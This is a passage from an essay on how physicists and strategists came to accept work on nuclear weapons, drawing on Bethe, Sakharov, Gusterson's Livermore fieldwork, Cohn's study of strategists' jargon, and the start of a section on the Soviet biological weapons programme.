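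People often read these remarks as a confession that physicists cannot resist an elegant problem, which is partly right. But Oppenheimer also testified that if the committee had known in 1949 what he knew by the time he testified, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. Because the new design was good enough to win over a room of sceptics in two days, Soviet physicists might well find it too. The design therefore made the work more attractive and also gave the objectors evidence that they couldn't prevent the bomb.

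That evidence justifies a change of mind only for someone who had opposed the bomb in the hope of preventing it. The majority had argued that the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and Oppenheimer testified that they "did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". A better design did not answer that objection or make the existing stock of atomic bombs any less adequate for retaliation.

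Oppenheimer also gave a good argument against building first and debating later. He said his moral doubts about the hydrogen bomb became strong when he realized the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. He thought there was a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing to use it, "but in fact we have not made it".

### Bethe's reversal

Teller visited Bethe in October 1949 to recruit him. The technical ideas impressed Bethe, but their purpose appalled him, and he talked it over at length with his wife. He then consulted Oppenheimer, who seemed just as undecided. Bethe made up his mind after a long conversation with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, in which they agreed that even victory in a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy what they wanted to preserve. He telephoned Teller to refuse.

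The following spring, Bethe argued in public that the only valid reason for building the bomb was to deter the Soviets from using theirs, and he repeated twelve physicists' call for a pledge never to use it first. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, he offered to work on the bomb. Over the following decades he gave three reasons for that decision.

The Korean War explains the timing of Bethe's decision to work on the hydrogen bomb, but it leaves his own arguments against the bomb largely unanswered. He had written in April that hydrogen bombs were useful only against the largest targets, which made them of little use in Korea, and he had already assumed a hostile Soviet Union. Presumably a general war now seemed closer. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1993)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bethe told the historian Richard Rhodes that the 1951 design was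 his main reason, and he confirmed the influence of Korea when Rhodes brought it up.

The design did not yet exist when Bethe started, so it cannot have been his reason for starting. At the 1954 hearing, he said he had started mainly because he hoped to prove a hydrogen bomb impossible. He gave the same reason in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982), an essay written in 1954 and declassified much later. A convincing proof would have applied to both the United States and the Soviet Union, and so made both safer.

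Trying to prove that a hydrogen bomb could not be built was an honourable aim but a poor plan. The committee had already pointed out that only a test, not theory, could show whether a given model worked. Bethe could at most hope to prove that one design would fail. Ulam and Fermi largely did this in 1950, and within months Ulam and Teller had replaced the design. Bethe wrote that his hope became untenable in the spring of 1951. Unlike Rotblat, who had asked to leave Los Alamos when his reason for being there no longer held, Bethe then did more work than before, including eight months at the laboratory in 1952.

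By then Bethe was relying on the belief that the bomb would be built anyway. "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would," he said in 1968, in a remark quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. He also told Rhodes that once the design existed, either the United States or the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and that it was better for the United States to do it first and do it better.

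These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If somebody else at Los Alamos would have done the same work equally well, the United States would have won the race without Bethe, and he could have refused without harming his country. He told Rhodes that his work was not critical to success, and joked that his main contribution was to point out that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, not 2.5. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, describe him as head of the laboratory's theoretical group for megaton weapons, which makes him sound harder to replace. If they are right, he may have helped his country win, but he couldn't also say that his refusal would have changed nothing.

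Bethe's own analysis also undermines the need to win. In 1950 he argued that ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate even if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. In his 1954 essay he still thought that a Soviet monopoly would not have left the United States in an untenable position. Yet he ended the essay by saying that anyone engaged in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". He could consistently prefer to be ahead, and he did welcome the better balance of power, but "must" is too strong if coming second was tolerable.

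Bethe never claimed to be sure that he had been right to work on the hydrogen bomb. "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing," he testified in 1954. In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists in all countries to stop creating and developing nuclear weapons. A reviewer in American Scientist called the appeal perhaps inconsistent with his past. But Bethe had justified his work by the race with the Soviet Union, and by 1995 the race was over and he no longer accepted that justification. This is some evidence that it had been his real reason and not a rationalization, although by then he had nothing to lose by giving it up.

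### Sakharov's reasons

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb effort in 1948. He writes in his *Memoirs* (1990) that he had turned down two earlier invitations to work on atomic weapons. Nobody asked him in 1948 whether he wanted to take part, but he says the energy he put into the work was his own. He proposed a bomb made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which the Soviets tested in August 1953 with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Bethe did not count it as a true hydrogen bomb, and Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, resented that.

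Sakharov found the physics thrilling but said it was not his main motive, since he could have found other absorbing problems. He and his colleagues believed that their country needed the bomb to keep a balance of power, and that parity would make war less likely. Rhodes, who had talked to some of the Soviet designers, told Bethe that they had felt the same desperation about America that the Los Alamos scientists had felt about Germany.

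In principle, the goal of parity gives a researcher a point at which to stop, unlike the goal of winning a race, because another bomb adds little once both sides can destroy each other. But the United States was trying to stay ahead while the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, so both kept building. Sakharov also kept working on weapons after parity. The Soviets tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and six years later he helped design the largest bomb ever exploded.

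Sakharov's dissent came from the tests. The 1955 explosion killed a young soldier and a two-year-old girl. At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast to bombs that would explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, replied with a bawdy joke implying that the scientists should make the weapon and leave the aiming to others. Oppenheimer had accepted a similar division of labour at Los Alamos, but Sakharov recalled being deeply hurt by the joke.

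He then calculated the harm from fallout. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years. Bethe had considered this in his 1950 article and dismissed it, because such slow decay makes the radioactivity weak. Sakharov drew the opposite conclusion, because slow decay also means that the carbon exposes every later generation. He assumed that even the smallest dose carries a proportionately small risk, added up the risks for everyone exposed, and estimated about 10,000 victims for each megaton exploded. Scientists still dispute that assumption for very low doses. If it is correct, each test did harm by adding a tiny risk to a very large number of people, much as each of Glover's bandits takes a single bean from every plate.

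The tests would cause these deaths even if they prevented a war, so parity did not answer this argument. In 1961 Sakharov urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. The next year he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another. He had more success promoting a partial ban, and in 1963 the two governments and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. Sakharov's standing as a bomb designer got him a hearing, which is what people hope for when they stay to have a say. He remained in weapons work until 1968, when an essay of his appeared abroad and the authorities barred him from secret research.

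### Would the Soviets have held back?

American supporters of the hydrogen bomb pointed to the Soviet atomic test and to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos who had spied for Moscow. They had little evidence of Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb itself. Oppenheimer, who had little more evidence, supposed that Soviet scientists were imitators and that the United States should therefore not take the lead. In 1954 Bethe still thought it an open question whether the Soviet Union had started work on the bomb by 1949.

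The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman announced the American programme, so his announcement may have sped up the Soviet work but could not have started it. In his 1988 introduction to Bethe's essay, the physicist Herbert York writes that the Soviet programme began in 1949 if not earlier. Rhodes told Bethe that a proposal had reached Stalin in 1946 and that work was under way by 1948.

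Moscow knew more about the American programme, thanks to Fuchs. The Soviets had good reason to think that the Americans wanted a hydrogen bomb, but Fuchs's information was misleading and they had no reliable account of how to make one. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), Bethe disputed the idea that the Soviets could have reached a usable weapon simply by developing what Fuchs had given them in 1946. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) adds that Fuchs could have passed on only Teller's mistaken assumptions and incomplete calculations.

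Sakharov thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He writes that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen it as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. Garwin and Gottfried treat his memoirs as conclusive, and the historian David Holloway reaches a similar conclusion in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Bethe told Rhodes that Sakharov might be right, but wondered whether an approach to the Soviets could have worked after Stalin died in 1953. Sakharov knew the weapons programme from the inside, but in 1949 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so his account of how Stalin would have reacted is an informed guess.

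In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York, who had directed the second American weapons laboratory at Livermore, asks what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. He argues that the committee's advice was basically correct. The United States had a large lead in atomic bombs, and by late 1952 it had tested one of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. York concludes that it could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up. Holloway and York can both be right, since Stalin would probably have gone ahead and the United States could probably have safely let him go first. If so, the belief that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway was true, but it did not show that Americans had to build it when they did.

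American restraint might also have slowed the Soviets without stopping them. In 1982 Bethe favoured a British scientist's theory that the Soviets had worked out the two-stage design from the debris of the 1952 American test. The British had learned from Soviet debris and needed three years to build their own bomb, the same interval that separated the American and Soviet tests. By 1993 Bethe had changed his mind, telling Rhodes that all the evidence pointed to an independent Soviet design. Sakharov recalls that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the American explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The Soviets could still learn from news of the test that such a bomb was possible.

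In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, proposed a more limited form of restraint. As Bethe described it to Rhodes, the United States would finish the device, announce that it could test it any day, and hold off unless another country tested first. If the Soviets refused to cooperate, the Americans would have lost little time. The US government rejected the idea and tested the device on 1 November.

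## Weapons designers and nuclear strategists in the 1980s

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. By the 1980s designing nuclear weapons there had become an ordinary career. New recruits had grown up with the hydrogen bomb, and nobody was asking them whether it should exist. Several researchers studied these designers and the strategists who planned for the weapons' use while both groups were still working. The researchers showed how newcomers get used to the job.

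### An anthropologist at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson was campaigning in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons when the campaign sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore designer. Gusterson was shocked to find that he liked Ramos. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he said that until then he had devoted his life to undoing the work of people he had never met. He gave up plans for doctoral fieldwork in Africa and moved to Livermore in 1987. He stayed two and a half years (*Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review, 1997) and wrote up the study as *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

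Gusterson says in *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a public talk, that he had no security clearance and could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria. His first contact was a designer who had escaped from North Korea as a young man and whose child was a Stanford student. Gusterson meant only to ask whether the study was feasible, but the man asked if he had brought a notebook, told him his life story for three hours, and the next day gave him the telephone numbers of five colleagues. They referred him to others, and he soon had dozens of willing subjects. He also shared three houses with people who worked at the laboratory, went to a different church most Sundays, and joined the singles' group and the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues, always telling people what he was doing.

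This gave Gusterson good access to the designers' lives but poor access to their work. Because the work was secret, he had to rely on interviews where an anthropologist would normally observe, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of his book. Finding interviewees through a chain of introductions probably also favoured people at ease with their jobs.

Police arrested more than a thousand protesters at the laboratory's gates in 1982, and by 1987 there was strong pressure to end nuclear testing. The designers therefore had years of practice in answering critics by the time they spoke to Gusterson, and some of what they told him may have been well rehearsed. But he arrived as an opponent of their work, so bias in their favor can hardly explain why he found them thoughtful.

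### How a physicist became a weapons designer

When Gusterson asked people why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that many had wanted to avoid the grant proposals and tenure battles of a university, or the narrower research of a company. They didn't say that they had wanted to design nuclear weapons, and only a few gave political reasons. One was the Korean designer, who wanted to help fight communism.

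Some selection happened before hiring. A professor whose students had gone on to the weapons laboratories told Gusterson that the kinder, gentler ones went there, while the cut-throat ones became professors. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that the laboratories attracted people by temperament more than by ideology. In the same years, many university physicists publicly refused money for missile defence, and they were unlikely to apply to the laboratories.

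The next stage was a "Q" security clearance, which regular staff needed and usually received within six months of hiring. Gusterson treats it as a rite of passage. *Working with Secrets*, from the disarmament group Los Alamos Study Group, reproduces a passage in which he calls secrecy "an anvil" on which the laboratory forges new scientists' identities. Keeping secrets set them apart as a privileged elite and taught them loyalty to the group. It also made them feel watched, and some began to monitor their own behavior, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings because going might look suspicious.

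Secrecy continued at home. One wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Others called themselves "science widows". Gusterson attributes the distance he found in these marriages only partly to secrecy, since he thinks physicists as a group are not much given to emotional intimacy. But because of secrecy, designers who had doubts about a particular weapon could not discuss them fully with their spouses, only with colleagues who had also chosen to build it.

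New designers trained as apprentices, working toward a nuclear test of their own. Gusterson described the process in a 2008 interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott. Designers competed to propose ideas, such as a smaller weapon or one that got more explosive power from less plutonium, and review committees accepted only a few. A designer whose idea was scheduled for testing then spent months working with chemists, engineers and machinists, and in the last weeks might work 80 hours a week and sleep on a cot in the office.

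The test took place in Nevada. A crew lowered the bomb, which everyone called a "device," into a deep hole along with a canister of instruments that took measurements in the tiny fraction of a second before the explosion vaporized them. The crew filled in the hole and everyone withdrew to a control room, where they saw only needles flickering on the equipment. Within a few hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater. By the late 1980s the United States was conducting about eighteen such tests a year, at up to $50 million each. After a test, people felt let down and empty, much as others do when they finish a dissertation.

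A successful nuclear test showed that the designer understood the physics and established the designer's standing. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson writes that Livermore tested people as much as weapons, and that the tests regulated the laboratory's hierarchy.

Gusterson also thinks that the tests reassured designers in a way they were barely aware of. When a weapon behaved as they had predicted, they came away feeling that people controlled the weapons. He argues that this confidence spread to nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. If it did, it was misplaced, because a test can show that a warhead explodes with the predicted force but not what a frightened government will do in a crisis. His claim about unconscious reassurance is hard to check, and he also offers the simpler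 explanation that scientists just like to do experiments.

### Professional identity

These stages gave a physicist a new professional identity. A recruit who had come for the lasers now belonged to a small group closed to outsiders and judged good work by whether the device performed as predicted. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, Gusterson writes that the laboratory shapes its employees' fears, joys and excitements as well as their beliefs and vocabulary.

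This kind of identity can keep people at work even if nobody has persuaded them of anything. A designer who stops believing that deterrence works also loses a craft, most of their friends and the reason for their 80-hour weeks, while someone who merely held that opinion can drop it without these losses. Outside criticism may strengthen designers' attachment to the work, because it sounds like an attack on them rather than on a policy. Gusterson calls the shared passion for invention a "source of binding energy" that held the scientists together when others questioned their mission.

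The designers' behavior after 1992, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had stopped testing, supports this. If they had cared only about deterring the Soviets, they might have welcomed the news. Instead they told Gusterson that the country was throwing them away, and one put a sign on his office door reading "Will work for food". Some took to camping at the Nevada test site on weekends, and younger designers were wistful about having missed the tests. Fear of losing their jobs could explain some of the distress, but it is less likely to explain the camping.

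### What the designers believed

Among the weapons designers Gusterson got to know at Livermore, liberals outnumbered conservatives, though he had expected to find conservative Republicans who feared communism. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or been active in the civil rights movement, and some gave money to environmental causes. (He found Los Alamos somewhat more Republican.) Between 70% and 75% of those he interviewed were active Christians, mostly in mainstream denominations such as the Catholic, Methodist and Episcopal churches. A few evangelicals believed that their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire, and Gusterson found them the most troubling to know. Most of the Christians saw little conflict between their faith and their job, although churches criticized the laboratory in the 1980s. MIT News attributes the criticism to local churches, while Yee says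 that Livermore's own churches differed sharply from their national organizations.

Gusterson asked designers whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, and whether they had nightmares about nuclear war. They answered "No, of course not" to both questions. They thought of the weapons as devices that made countries behave. They also thought that only Western countries were stable and rational enough to have them, so the same work would be unethical in Iran or North Korea.

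This confidence made possible a moral argument that surprised Gusterson. One man had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and then entered a very poor job market for physicists. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would be used to kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Others agreed that working on hydrogen bombs was morally cleaner than working on napalm.

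The argument holds only if nuclear weapons are certain never to be used. If a weapon has one chance in a thousand of killing ten million people, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than most designers of conventional weapons will ever be responsible for. A defender of deterrence can reply that the weapon also prevents wars, and that the deaths it avoids should be counted too. That is a serious reply, but it depends on how likely the weapon is to be used and how likely it is to prevent a war, and nobody knows either probability.

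Scoles (2025) points out in *Countdown* that deterrence also requires the other side to believe the weapons might be used, which in practice means that someone must be willing to use them. She finds that staff at the American weapons laboratories still talk about deterrence in eerily similar words, and she calls it an untestable belief, since nobody can rerun history without nuclear weapons. The designers' main justification is therefore very hard to give up, whether or not it is a rationalization, because only a nuclear war would clearly refute it.

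Designers could have checked some of their other premises but often had not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States ratified in 1970, commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. Gusterson found that most people at the laboratories didn't know about this commitment. When one well-educated warhead designer told him flatly that he was wrong about it, Gusterson angrily mailed him a photocopy of the treaty. The designers justified their work mainly on political grounds, but they put far less effort into the politics than into the physics.

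When Gusterson asked weapons designers whether they had thought about the ethics of their work, one after another told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues did not. They could not all be right, and Gusterson concluded that people did think about ethics but had nowhere at the laboratory to discuss it together. Some may also have been flattering themselves by claiming to be more conscientious than their colleagues. If Gusterson is right, the silence helped to keep people at work, because a designer with doubts would see calm colleagues and conclude that nobody else was worried.

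### Los Alamos and Sandia

The political scientist Debra Rosenthal was harsher in *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). She interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that engineers complete weapons around the nuclear parts. She reported that the ethics of their own work never came up in conversation, and that people fell back on platitudes such as "we are the good guys". Gusterson quotes this in *Nuclear Rites*, along with a similar judgement from Donald King, an administrator who quit to join the anti-nuclear movement. King thought most employees, himself included, had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good.

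The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rosenthal found that people didn't talk to one another about ethics, and Gusterson's designers told him the same. Rosenthal and Gusterson disagree about what people thought in private, which Gusterson had the advantage of studying by living among them for years. But his questions may also have prompted some of the reflection he recorded, since someone who has never considered a moral question can still answer it when a friendly visitor asks.

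Rosenthal's subjects gave reasons much like those at Livermore. One hydrogen bomb designer told her that stars and bombs are a lot alike, "but you don't get to design a star". His only regret, according to Kirkus Reviews, was that he had never seen a test above ground. Others mentioned the equipment, the salaries and the cachet of secret work, and occasionally patriotism. Publishers Weekly's *At the Heart of the Bomb* notes that many thought of themselves as working not on bombs but on a tiny, technically interesting part of a larger project. This is what Bandura calls diffusion of responsibility. They knew what the larger project was, but the division of labour affected what they paid attention to.

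Rosenthal describes why people found it hard to leave. One man said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is ..." Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé. Some academics refused to send preprints, the early copies of papers that scientists use to keep up with their field, to anyone doing secret work. A doctoral adviser had warned one Los Alamos scientist that he would be lost forever from civilization. A young weapons designer who hoped to get out complained that nobody outside could review his group's work, so people could do very bad physics without anyone noticing.

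Leaving was therefore easiest in the first year or two, before most people had learned enough to judge the work. A designer who began to have doubts after fifteen years had a family to support and a résumé with little on it. Someone in that position could stay without changing their beliefs, but staying may encourage a change, since it is uncomfortable to think badly of a job one can't afford to quit. When physicists did resign on ethical grounds, their colleagues tolerated or ignored them, and the resignations don't seem to have given anyone's objections more influence.

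### Numbing, doubling or a learned outlook

In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen tried to explain how decent people could do this work without distress. They drew on extensive interviews with physicists and retired admirals, and on Lifton's earlier study of doctors who had served the Nazis. They described "psychic numbing", in which a person stops feeling the meaning of what they are doing, and "doubling", in which a person develops a second self to do it.

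Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, describes doubling in nuclear strategists as the formation of a "nuclear weapons self" somewhat apart from the ordinary self. In Lifton's account, this second self adapts to the strategists' working world and protects the person from guilt and from anxiety about death. The person still has a conscience, but it becomes tied to the weapons, so that building them well becomes a duty. Colleagues who share the same unexamined assumptions sustain the second self. Lifton insists that he is not equating strategists with Nazi doctors, only applying a psychological mechanism that can occur in very different people. Doubling is an extreme form of psychological compartmentalization because it divides the self, not just a person's knowledge.

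Gusterson explains the designers' behavior without invoking a second self. In his account, they had one conscience, and the laboratory taught them that deterrence saves lives. They were proud of their work and could give reasons for it. The two accounts overlap somewhat, because Gusterson also told Caldicott that designers had a rich vocabulary of birth for their bombs and had banished the language of death, which he said could be seen as a form of denial.

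Reviewers criticized *The Genocidal Mentality* for comparing weapons designers with the Nazis. Kirkus Reviews found the book's insights into numbing and doubling revealing but was not persuaded that deterrence resembled Nazi racism. First Things' *The Counterculture's New Mind* objected that the book leaves out intention, since the Nazi doctors took part in a regime's crimes while the designers aimed to deter a regime from aggression. This objection also weakens the theory of doubling. People need a second self to protect them from guilt only if they would otherwise feel guilty, and a designer who sincerely believes that the weapons prevent war may have nothing to feel guilty about. First Things also complained that the book treats disagreement with its views as a symptom of fear. If it does, nothing a designer said could count as evidence against those views.

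Hans Bethe, who had built the weapons himself, also reviewed the book. In his review, *The genocidal mentality* (Bethe, 1990), he argued that politics was probably the strongest motive, citing the race against Germany and the fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. This explains well why governments started the programmes and why physicists of his generation joined, but it explains less well the designers of 1987, who told Gusterson about the lasers.

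Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the two explanations. If designers were suppressing fear or guilt, it should show up where they were not guarding against it, such as in their sleep, in what their spouses noticed, or in their physical reactions to film of burn victims. Researchers could compare them with equally qualified physicists in other jobs. Gusterson took a step in this direction by asking about nightmares, but a numbed person would also have answered no.

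Doubling also implies that people would judge the weapons differently in different parts of their lives. A designer might accept the work at the laboratory but be unable to reconcile it with his religious beliefs. Gusterson, who went to church with designers, found that most had reconciled the two quite comfortably. This is evidence for a single learned outlook over doubling, though an interviewer who pressed them harder might have found more strain.

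The best evidence would come from a study that followed the same designers from before they were hired until after their first test, but nobody seems to have done one. Gusterson's own experience was a small, unintended version of such a study. He came to Livermore afraid of the bomb and having bad dreams about it, and after years among the designers he no longer had the dreams. Doubling explains this poorly, because he had never built a weapon and so had no guilt to escape. The change is compatible with numbing if numbing just means that a fear fades in the company of people who don't share it. In that broader sense, numbing may be one result of socialization.

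Gusterson interviewed three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One called the blast spectacular and interesting. Another found it stunning but had a "very heavy feeling" that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, felt his heart pounding and urinated in his trousers. He could talk about the technology as fluently as anyone, but he eventually stopped working on the weapons. Three people are too few to establish a pattern. Still, after the tests moved underground in 1963, new designers saw only the needles on instruments. They may have had no terror to suppress, because nothing had ever provoked it.

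*Nuclear Rites* ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people Gusterson studied, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and anti-nuclear activists. This is an unusual check on an author, and Gusterson deserves credit for including it. Such comments can correct factual errors and show whether people recognize themselves in the description. They can't settle the dispute with Lifton and Markusen, because a person with a second self would not necessarily know about it, and most people would rather be told they have a moral outlook than a disorder.

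A moral outlook may be wrong even if people have learned it and can defend it. MIT Technology Review's reviewer, who had earlier written a book about a nuclear weapons community, complained that Gusterson describes competing beliefs but declines to judge between them. The complaint is fair, although explaining how people came to believe something is different from deciding whether it is true.

Within a decade, Livermore went from insisting that nuclear testing was essential to saying that it was not, which is some evidence of how firmly it held a belief that it used to justify its work. In the late 1980s, the laboratory argued that only continued testing could ensure that ageing weapons were reliable. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the only public dissenter inside the laboratory, told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by remanufacturing them. In May 1993,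 at a meeting with the energy secretary, one of the laboratory directors offered to manage without tests if the government provided the same resources as before. The government agreed to a programme of simulations and experiments, at first worth $4.5 billion a year.

Better computers and lasers gave the designers some legitimate reasons to change their minds. But the director made the offer before the laboratories had most of this equipment. The leaders, at least, seem to have cared more about keeping the institution going than about the argument they had used to defend it. Individual designers may have been more sincere, and older ones continued to say that nothing could really replace a live test.

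### Learning to talk like a strategist

Designers built the weapons, while a separate group of civilian experts worked out how governments might use them or threaten to use them. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop given by these "defense intellectuals". She was aghast at how calmly they discussed nuclear war, but she liked many of them and found them unusually charming, funny and decent. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes the year she then spent at the university centre that had hosted the workshop. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training, and learned the analysts' language.

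Some of this language was euphemism. A "clean bomb" gets most of its energy from fusion, so it releases less energy as radiation and more as blast. Calling it "clean" implies that only the radiation is dirty, even though the blast also kills people.

Other expressions made the weapons seem friendly. On a tour of a nuclear submarine, an officer asked visitors if they wanted to put a hand through a hole and "pat the missile". Months later, a man who had missed a trip to an air base told Cohn enviously that he had heard she got to pat a B-1 bomber. Cohn interprets the patting as sexual possession, and her article is famous for cruder examples. But she warns against inferring anyone's motives from imagery found throughout the culture. She also notes that people pat babies and dogs, and patting a missile makes it seem just as small and harmless.

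Her most revealing example, which contains no euphemism, comes from a magazine article by Charles Krauthammer about a world in which each missile carries one warhead. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires them all destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Krauthammer concludes that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed".

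Cohn could not understand how anyone could think the aggressor was worse off when a thousand nuclear explosions had just devastated the other country. She made sense of the claim only when she asked who or what it was about and realized it was about the missiles. The aggressor is worse off because it has fewer missiles left, regardless of how many people have died.

A strategist could fairly reply that the calculation has a humane purpose. If striking first leaves a country with fewer missiles than its enemy, its leaders have less reason to strike, and counting missiles helps strategists identify arrangements where this is true. A narrower version of Cohn's criticism still holds, because people who use the calculation every day may forget they are assuming that only the number of surviving missiles could tempt a government to start a nuclear war.

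### What the language did to Cohn

Cohn found the jargon fun. The acronyms were quick and racy, and using them made her feel like an insider. She also began to feel that mastering the words gave her some control over the weapons. The more she took part in these conversations, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. AI staff may take similar comfort in talking about their "probability of doom".

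She then tried asking well-informed questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she went back to the jargon, they took her seriously, but she could no longer say some things. Using the word "peace" marked a speaker as a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

Eventually she had trouble even thinking about what she couldn't say. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn. She would get excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later realize with horror that she had forgotten the moral one. Sometimes she reached an insight about the assumptions all the strategists shared, then realized she had known it before she arrived.

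Cohn thinks the change came partly from the position the language puts a speaker in. She contrasts a description, based on survivors' accounts, of blackened, faceless people screaming in the dust with a general's remarks about keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment". The technical language can describe only what happens to the people who use the weapons, not to their victims. So she doubts that blunter words would help much. An analyst could say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" and still reason about a model in which only weapons count.

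Bandura's theory treats euphemism as a way of avoiding self-blame. Cohn had little to blame herself for, since she had no part in building or planning for the weapons, but the language affected her anyway. She kept her opinions, as her article shows, but for a time she lost her fear and her habit of thinking about the victims. A person in this condition can sincerely say that a catastrophe is possible and go calmly back to work.

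Some strategists knew that their models were unrealistic. Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which they justified using the models by saying that the models were important because "other people" believed in them. When Kull asked who these people were, the strategists could not name any. This looks much more like a rationalization than the designers' faith in deterrence does, because the strategists kept relying on a premise after they had been asked to support it and could not.

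Cohn's study has limits. It is mainly her account of her own thinking, supported by remarks from other newcomers who said that after a while "you stop hearing it". She opposed nuclear weapons and set out to explain how others could think as they did. She studied people who analysed the weapons, not those who built them. Designers had to test their ideas in Nevada, while strategists judged theories of limited nuclear war largely by their consistency, so the language may have influenced strategists more than designers. She didn't show that the language altered any decision about building or using a weapon.

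### A later reader's experience

In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025), Colleen Larkin returns to Cohn's article as a scholar of nuclear strategy. She first read it in 2016 as a student at Wellesley, a women's college, and it helped draw her into the field. She saw the vocabulary partly as a challenge, something she had to master to compete with the men. She knew how learning it had affected Cohn, but it affected her too. Years later she noticed that she was frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon, and decided that recoiling was probably the most normal response to it.

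Larkin's experience is not fully independent evidence, since she had read Cohn and knew what to look for, but it suggests that a warning is not enough to prevent the change. She has also become more sympathetic to the people Cohn studied. She now understands how policymakers can think as they do, and regards them as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology. She thinks anyone who works on the subject probably needs some psychological compartmentalization, and that most people in the field want to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

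Larkin considers it an open question whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, and what happens when an outsider who doesn't speak it suddenly has to decide. She also doubts that the language has removed moral feeling from the profession. The closest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear policy experts was over the civilians who might die in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

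## The Soviet biological weapons programme

The American weapons designers of the 1980s were deterring a real Soviet nuclear arsenal. In the same years, tens of thousands of people in the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons. Their superiors told them that the Americans were doing the same, although the Americans had stopped more than a decade earlier.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. According to the documentary *The Living Weapon*, the United States had by then been running a secret germ weapons programme for more than 25 years. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years, with reporters watching. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling these weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein,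 2012) reports that Britain had wanted them, but the Americans and the Soviets took them out of the draft.

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, and at about the time it signed the treaty it began a much larger effort based on genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Ken Alibek, who became second-in-command of the new programme's main agency, Biopreparat, and later defected, dates the decree to 1973. Biopreparat posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization but answered to the Ministry of Defence. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), puts the whole programme's staff in the late 1980s at more than 60,000, about half of them at Biopreparat.

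### Why Moscow did not believe Nixon

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation around former American weapons buildings that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. In a sense he was right, because the empty buildings showed only that no weapons work was being done there. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had closed their government laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which a visit to any one site could not disprove. Zilinskas says Russian officials still make this claim.

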